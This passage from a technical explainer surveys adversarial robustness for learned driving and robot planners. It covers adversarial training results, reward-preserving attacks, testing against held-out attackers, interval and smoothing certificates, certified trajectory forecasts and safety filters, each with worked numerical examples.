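They also give a mathematical argument. Training continues until the largest error on inputs covered by the safety rule is at most δ. If the network's average error on its training data can't fall below δ, and its error on new data is no lower, then its average error outside the rule is at least as large as inside it. This follows almost directly from the assumptions. Because the argument compares two groups of inputs for the same network, it doesn't prove that normal training would have done better outside the rule, which only the robot tests show.

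Those tests covered one robot with small training sets. The networks also learned by imitation, with a fixed correct action for each input. Unlike a planner trained by reinforcement learning, they could not learn that keeping farther from obstacles makes a false reading less dangerous.

### Later evidence

Three members of the team returned to the question a year later in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), which tested 456 models, including larger networks and newer training methods. For the driving task, networks learned to predict road curvature from camera images and then steered a simulated car in closed loop.

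Most normally trained networks completed all 200 drives in the summer and winter conditions they were trained on. No network trained on the larger attacks could drive safely. Larger networks and vision transformers held up best under heavy adversarial training. That training builds resistance to tiny pixel changes, but it made all networks worse in the autumn and night scenes they were not trained on.

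Results on the gesture task were more hopeful. Lechner and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 304 million parameters on attacks of up to 8 colour steps, and also disturbed its weights during training. It classified 88.9 per cent of new images correctly and 89.7 per cent of validation images under attack. With normal training, the same network scored 85.9 and 20.8 per cent, so robust training did not reduce its accuracy. The most accurate model, a smaller transformer with normal training, reached 94.1 per cent on new images but only 0.8 per cent under attack. Small convolutional networks lost much more accuracy from robust training. For example, ResNet50 fell from 93.5 to 51.8 per cent on new images when trained on attacks of 8 steps.

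The team concluded that the lost accuracy still outweighed the benefits, though combining several methods might eventually close the gap. That 2021 conclusion no longer holds for every kind of robust training. CARRL and IGCARL completed all their turns when not under attack. Training against dangerous drivers can even improve ordinary driving, as CAT did when it cut crashes in unaltered recorded traffic by a third. A planner may meet a driver who cuts in on any trip, so that training is useful in ordinary traffic, whereas training on computed changes to its input mostly makes it rely less on accurate readings.

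### Gentler and better-timed attacks

Raising the attack budget gradually during training, as in ADV-PPOL, can reduce the loss of performance in ordinary driving. This helps the policy learn the task, but the finished policy still needs a wide margin because it must withstand the full budget. The losses in the table above occurred despite the gradual increase.

Training can also mix clean and attacked data, as CARRL does, but mixing is not enough. The 2021 scanner network was trained on normal examples alongside its safety rule and still failed in narrow spaces.

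CARRL also uses a third approach, which is to attack the planner only at critical moments in training. Without an attack, CARRL drove better than HFRRL, the version trained under continuous attack. This comparison can't separate the effect of attack timing from that of clean data, because HFRRL had no clean steps to learn from. Together, the timed attacks and clean data kept CARRL's success rate high, but it was the slowest of the planners compared.

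### Reward-preserving attacks

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, January 2026) proposes adjusting the strength of each attack to the situation. In its example, a robot that has to cross a narrow bridge can recover from badly falsified observations on open ground, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing almost impossible. The robot then learns nothing useful from the attack, or learns to avoid the bridge.

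Their rule requires each attack to leave part of the reward within reach:

$$Q_{\text{attacked}} \ge Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{normal}}-Q_{\text{worst}}).$$

Each Q is the most future reward that any policy could earn under those conditions after a given action. If Q is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst attack, an α of 0.6 requires that at least 68 remain achievable. An attack that leaves 90 achievable on open ground is allowed, but if the same attack would leave only 30 on the bridge, the program has to weaken it there.

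α also determines how much ordinary performance the policy gives up for safety. Near the limit set by the rule, each option's value is α times its normal reward plus 1 − α times its worst-case reward. Suppose a fast route earns 100 normally and 40 in the worst case, while a slow one earns 90 and 60. With an α of 0.6, the slow route scores higher, 78 to 76. With an α of 0.8, the fast route does, 88 to 84. In a small grid world, planning for the worst case made the agent avoid the path to the goal, but with an α of 0.3 the agent reached it.

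A neural network can't compute these values exactly, so the program trains a critic to estimate the future reward for each attack size, using a slowly updated copy of the policy in place of the best policy. At each step, it tries 40 sizes and sets the limit at the largest one that preserves enough reward. It then draws the actual size at random, with a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the limit. The average attack is about a fifth of the limit, so the policy trains mostly on mild attacks, with an occasional severe one.

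Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with attacks on its observations. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Policies trained at one fixed attack size were robust mainly at that size. Training at random sizes gave broader protection, but the reward-preserving policy earned more reward both without an attack and at every attack size in the main test. Under other types of attack, some specialised policies did slightly better at particular sizes but worse without an attack or under stronger ones.

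The method has not yet shown the same benefit for a car in traffic. It also protects reward rather than safety. Liu's maximum-cost attack made a robot break the speed limit while earning more reward than usual, so this rule would treat the attack as harmless. To protect safety, a planner would need a similar rule that ensures it can still meet its cost limit.

### Useful and harmful caution

Driving more slowly is reasonable if it avoids crashes. Under its own attacker at a budget of 0.05, CARRL completed every turn in which it didn't crash, so its caution never kept it from finishing. But under continuous attack, it ran out of time more often than HFRRL did. Reporting only collisions would hide that difference. Training on scenes where a crash is unavoidable can also make a planner stop too often.

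Caution can also endanger the traffic behind. Suppose a planner mistakes sensor noise for a hazard and brakes from 15 m/s at its full 7.6 m/s². The driver behind, also travelling at 15 m/s, reacts after 1 second and brakes at 5 m/s². The planner's car stops in 14.8 metres and the car behind needs 37.5, so they collide unless the gap was at least 22.7 metres. If the planner had braked at 3 m/s², a gap of 4 metres would have been enough. A planner that instead drives steadily at a lower speed gives other drivers time to adjust.

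The left-turn results provide little evidence about this danger because the surrounding cars don't get distracted as people do. They follow the intelligent driver model, a formula that adjusts each car's speed to the gap ahead. A fuller test would include inattentive drivers behind the planner's car and count the collisions that its braking causes, including those that don't involve it.

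## How can protection against unknown attacks be tested or guaranteed?

No test can cover attacks that nobody has thought of. A test can still show whether a planner withstands attackers it didn't train against, and a mathematical guarantee can cover every attack within a stated limit. So far, these guarantees hold for small changes to the input and short simulated tasks.

### Attacking the finished planner

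The tester should freeze the planner's network and then train new attackers against it. As Liang and colleagues explain, earlier work proved that the strongest attacker on a fixed policy can be found by solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The frozen planner becomes part of the attacker's environment, and the attacker's action is the change it makes to the observation. This problem can be harder than the planner's own task, so one failed attack is only weak evidence that the planner is safe. The tester should train several attackers from different random seeds, train the developers' own attackers further, and report the result of the most harmful one.

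Testers should keep whole families of attack out of the planner's training. If the planner trained on observations that an attacker falsified using gradients, the tester could hold out slowly growing errors, delayed commands and dangerous drivers. A new random seed for a familiar attack isn't enough, because a defence may work only against a narrow kind of attack, as happened in Go. Developers also must not use the held-out attacks to choose the final version. A developer who trains ten planners and keeps the one that does best under a held-out attack has in effect trained on that attack.

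Tests should vary the attack budget from zero to well above the training value and let the attacker act at one step, at a few steps or throughout the trip. If a planner crashes less often when the attacker has a larger budget or more steps to attack, the attacker has missed stronger attacks, and the tester has to search harder or at least reuse the best attack from the smaller budget.

Tests should include some attacks that don't use gradients, because a defence can block gradients without making the planner safer. If a planner rounds every distance to the nearest metre, a tiny change in distance usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the input. A change of 2 metres may still cause a crash, and random search, Bayesian optimisation or an attacker that learns by trial and error could find it. Oikarinen and colleagues cite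 a study in which stronger attacks broke 13 published defences for neural networks.

For each attack, the tester should report the share of trips that ended in a collision and the share that the car didn't finish. The same figures without an attack, along with the average trip time, show how much the protection worsens normal driving.

### What 200 crash-free runs show

Suppose a planner completes 200 runs under one attack without a crash. If its true crash rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper limit is the crash rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

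$$(1-p)^{200}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/200}=0.0149 .$$

The true rate could therefore still be about 1.5 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of crash-free runs gives almost the same answer.

| Crash-free runs | 95% upper limit on the crash rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

A single crash in 200 runs would raise the limit from 1.5 to 2.35 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Running 10 traffic layouts 20 times each provides less information than running 200 different layouts once each.

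The limit applies only to the attack, budget and traffic in the test. Another attacker might make the same planner crash every time. Testing more attackers makes it more likely that at least one limit is wrong. If 20 attackers each fail to cause a crash in any of 200 runs, a tester who wants 95 per cent confidence in all 20 limits together has to raise each one to about 3 per cent.

### Certifying a single decision

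A certificate is a calculation that covers every change in a stated set, including changes no attacker has tried. The interval method RADIAL uses in training can also certify a planner's decision in a particular situation.

Here is an example with invented weights. A planner receives two normalised numbers, the gap to the car ahead (g = 0.2) and its own speed (v = 0.5). One layer of its network computes a score for each of two actions, and the planner takes the action with the higher score:

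$$\text{brake}=2v-g-0.3=0.5, \qquad \text{keep speed}=v+g-0.4=0.3 .$$

Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.03. The lowest possible score for braking is 2 × 0.47 − 0.23 − 0.3 = 0.41, with the lowest speed and the largest gap. The highest possible score for keeping speed is 0.53 + 0.23 − 0.4 = 0.36, with the highest speed and the largest gap. Braking would still score higher even if both happened at once, so no attack within this limit can change the decision.

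With a budget of 0.05, the score for braking could fall to 0.35 and the score for keeping speed could rise to 0.40. The intervals overlap, so the interval method can't certify the decision, even though no attack within that budget can change it. The lowest score for braking requires a low speed reading and the highest score for keeping speed requires a high one, and the attacker can't supply both at once. If we subtract one score from the other before computing the bounds, braking stays ahead by at least 0.05. The interval method certifies budgets below 0.04, while the true limit is about 0.067. In a deep network, this looseness in the bounds builds up from layer to layer.

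Certified guarantees for image inputs have covered only small changes. In *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019) trained Atari agents that were certifiably robust when each pixel changed by one brightness step out of 255, or about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A certificate covers only the situation it was computed for. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term "certified defense" for training methods like theirs because these methods can't provide certificates on unseen data. A car could compute a new certificate at every step. It would have only the false observation, but if the attack stays within its budget, the true observation lies within that budget of the false one. If the decision is the same for every observation in that range, it is also the same for the true one.

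Even then, the certificate only establishes that the attack didn't change the action, so a planner that always accelerates would pass. A planner that outputs a precise acceleration will almost always change it slightly under attack, so its certificate has to give a range of accelerations instead.

Oikarinen and colleagues also use the intervals to estimate the damage over a whole episode. At each step, their Greedy Worst-Case Reward test lists the actions that the intervals don't rule out and takes the one that the policy rates lowest. The test can be too pessimistic. In the example with a budget of 0.05, it would select "keep speed", although no real attacker could cause that. It can also be too optimistic, because the action rated lowest now doesn't always lead to the worst outcome later.

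### Guarantees for a whole episode

If a certificate for single decisions fails at even one step, it no longer guarantees the result of the trip. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore certified the outcome of the whole episode. Their method adds fresh random noise to each observation before the policy receives it. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the policy succeeds with probability p under this noise alone, its probability of success under attack is at least

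$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right), \qquad B=\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert\delta_t\rVert^2}.$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, δ_t is the attacker's change at step t, and B is the attacker's budget for the entire episode. The attacker can divide this budget in any way, including concentrating it on a few critical moments, and can adapt to everything that has happened so far. "Success" can be any outcome that a program can check, such as a left turn without a collision.

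For example, with p = 0.99 and σ = 0.2, a total budget of 0.2 gives Φ(2.33 − 1), or 91 per cent. A budget of 0.4 gives 63 per cent.

These budgets are much smaller than those used in the attacks on the left-turn planners. Changing all 26 inputs by 0.05 at five steps uses a total budget of 0.255 × √5 = 0.57, which lowers the guarantee to 30 per cent. If the attacker does this at all 30 steps, the guarantee is practically zero. To guarantee 90 per cent success against the five-step attack, σ would have to be about 0.55. With highway-env's example scaling, the planner would then have to succeed in 99 per cent of its trips despite typical random errors of 55 metres in every position and 11 m/s in every speed.

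The probability p also has to be estimated from test runs. After 200 successful runs, the tester can assume only that p is at least 98.5 per cent. With B equal to σ, this guarantees 88 per cent success under attack. After 10,000 successful runs, the guarantee rises to about 99 per cent. These runs take place in a simulator, so the result applies to real roads only to the extent that the simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

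In a one-point version of Pong and in Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, the guaranteed reward was higher than an undefended agent's measured reward under attack. For a full game of Pong, played to 21 points, the guarantee was useless. Its formula allows for tasks in which one early change ruins everything that follows, but in Pong a lost point has little effect on the next one. The attacker's total budget has to grow with the length of the game to do the same damage, but the agent can't tolerate more noise in a longer game. A long drive through many junctions would raise the same problem.

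*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) used smoothing to certify both single actions and total reward, with a separate limit on the attack at each step. In the game Freeway, a RADIAL agent kept the same action under image changes of length up to about 1.6, which is enough to turn two pixels from black to white or to change every pixel of an 84-by-84 image by 0.019. One of the paper's methods searches every sequence of actions that an attacker could cause and finds the lowest reward. This method gave the tightest guarantees, but it needs an environment without randomness, and some searches took days. On the highway-env driving task, the paper limited the search to 10 steps.

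Smoothing a decision with 10,000 noisy copies of the observation took 2 to 9 seconds, far too long for a moving car. A later paper, *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), computes the guaranteed reward directly by optimisation.

### Certificates for forecasts and controllers

Recent certificates in this field mostly cover the forecasting module. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) ran pedestrian predictors on 100 noisy copies of the observed paths and took the median forecast. With one model, this took less than 0.1 seconds on a graphics card. The certificates covered changes to the observed paths with a total length of up to 0.1 metres. The average forecast error 4.8 seconds ahead was 1.14 to 1.23 metres, and the certified worst case was about 2 metres.

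About 10 per cent of the forecasts made without an attack predicted a collision with another pedestrian. Under attack, the certificates couldn't rule out a collision in 49 to 57 per cent of cases. The certified region contains only the forecasts that an attacker could cause, so the pedestrian may walk outside it.

TrajRS, by Zhang and colleagues, certifies all the paths a model might predict instead of only the best one. In one scene, where forecasts counted as safe if they were within an average of 2 metres of the true path, two of four models had certificates for changes of up to 0.73 metres and the other two had none. A 2-metre error can place a pedestrian on the pavement instead of in the road, and the certificate only ensures that at least half of the noisy copies of the input still lead to safe forecasts. The calculation also needs the pedestrian's true future path, so it can evaluate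 a model on recordings but can't protect a car while it drives.

Smoothing may also reduce accuracy. In one case, Schumann and colleagues used it to cut a vehicle predictor's error under a 1-metre attack from 6.3 to 1.1 metres, but the error without an attack rose from 0.12 to 0.38 metres. These are measured errors, with no certified bound.

Averaging causes a problem when there are two likely outcomes. If an oncoming car will either turn or wait, the average forecast has it stopping halfway through the turn. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the noisy forecasts into groups and averages within each group. In a test on 200 recorded situations without an attack, a simulated driver went when the forecast gave at least a 95 per cent chance that the other car would wait. With this grouping, both cars went at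 the same time in 2.5 per cent of cases, compared with 7.5 and 16.5 per cent for two methods that average all the forecasts together.

They also applied the method to a learned controller for a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that could fly around obstacles on either side. In one set of 100 flights, the original controller crashed 36 times. With ordinary smoothing it crashed 41 times, because averaging the left and right paths led straight into the obstacle. With grouped smoothing it crashed 10 times. However, the certificate covers only the controller's output at each step and does not limit the probability of a crash during a whole flight.

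### Safety filters

A safety filter can override the learned planner at run time, and there are several ways to define what it checks.

A shield uses a simplified model of the traffic to work out in advance which actions are safe. It allows an action only if the car will still have a safe option afterwards, whatever the other vehicles do within the model. Suppose a left turn takes 3 seconds and oncoming cars in the model can drive at up to 20 m/s. The shield then requires a gap of at least 60 metres. If the planner selects the turn when an oncoming car is 50 metres away, the shield makes it wait, even if that car is currently driving slowly enough for the turn to be completed safely.

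A control barrier function, h, measures the remaining safety margin and must stay at or above zero. For a car approaching a stopped lorry, h can be the gap d minus the stopping distance. The filter checks

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2a}, \qquad \frac{dh}{dt}\ge -k\,h ,$$

where a is the strongest braking available and k is a constant that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large but only slowly when it is small. In the earlier braking example, the car drives at 15 m/s and needs 14.8 metres to stop, so at a gap of 22.3 metres the margin is 7.5 metres. Let k be 1 per second. If the planner wants to keep its speed, the margin would shrink by 15 metres per second, twice the permitted rate. The filter makes the car brake at 3.8 m/s², the gentlest braking that meets the condition.

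Reachability analysis calculates every situation from which a collision could follow even if the car responds as well as it can. The filter blocks any action that could lead to one of those situations. Suppose the planner's car follows another, both at 15 m/s. The front car can brake at 7.6 m/s² and stop in 14.8 metres. The planner's car needs half a second to react and can count on braking at only 5 m/s² on a wet road, so it needs 30 metres. A gap below 15.2 metres could therefore end in a crash, and the filter would block an action that closes the gap to 12 metres. Exact calculations quickly become impractical as the number of vehicles grows, so designers have to simplify.

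### When the filter's inputs are false

A filter that receives the same falsified observations as the planner can approve a dangerous action even if its calculation is correct. Suppose an attacker makes the gap to the lorry look 5 metres longer than it is. A filter that intervenes only at the last safe moment brakes when the measured gap is 14.8 metres. The true gap is then 9.8 metres, so the car hits the lorry at 8.7 m/s.

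One remedy is to give the filter a bound on the measurement error and have it brake for the worst case within that bound. If the true gap may be 5 metres shorter than measured and the true speed 1 m/s higher, the car could be travelling at 16 m/s and need 16.8 metres to stop. The filter then has to brake at a measured gap of 21.8 metres. The drawback is that the car stops 7 metres short when the readings are accurate. If the attacker can make the gap look 8 metres longer than it is, the car still hits the lorry, at about 4 m/s. No margin helps if the lorry is missing from the filter's input.

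An independent sensor can help in both cases. For example, a radar could send its distance readings directly to the filter, bypassing the perception software that the attacker has compromised. If the filter always uses the shorter of the two distances, the attacker has to falsify both to hide the lorry. But falsifying either one could make the car brake unnecessarily and endanger the traffic behind it. With three sensors, the filter can use the middle reading, which stays within the normal error range if only one sensor is under attack. The sensors must be independent, because a shared data connection would let one intruder alter all three, and heavy rain may affect several at once.

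### What each approach assumes

| Approach | What it can establish | What it covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with new attackers | A limit on the crash rate | Only the attacks in the test | Independent runs in realistic traffic |
| Interval certificate | The decision stays the same in one situation | Every input change within the budget | The original decision was safe |
| Policy smoothing | A minimum success rate for an episode | Every observation attack within a total budget | The simulator matches reality |
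| Smoothed forecast | Limits on how far an attack can move a forecast | Changes to observed paths up to a set size | The planner copes with the remaining error |
| Safety filter | The car avoids the collisions described in the model | Modelled traffic and disturbances | Accurate inputs or a correct error bound, and working brakes |

These approaches protect against different things. A certificate for observation attacks doesn't cover a driver who actually cuts in, because the observation is then correct. A filter can handle that driver only if its model includes the manoeuvre. For example, the shield at the junction allows a turn when an oncoming car is 65 metres away. The shield's model rules out a speed of 25 m/s, but a car at that speed would arrive after 2.6 seconds, while the planner's car was still crossing the oncoming lane.
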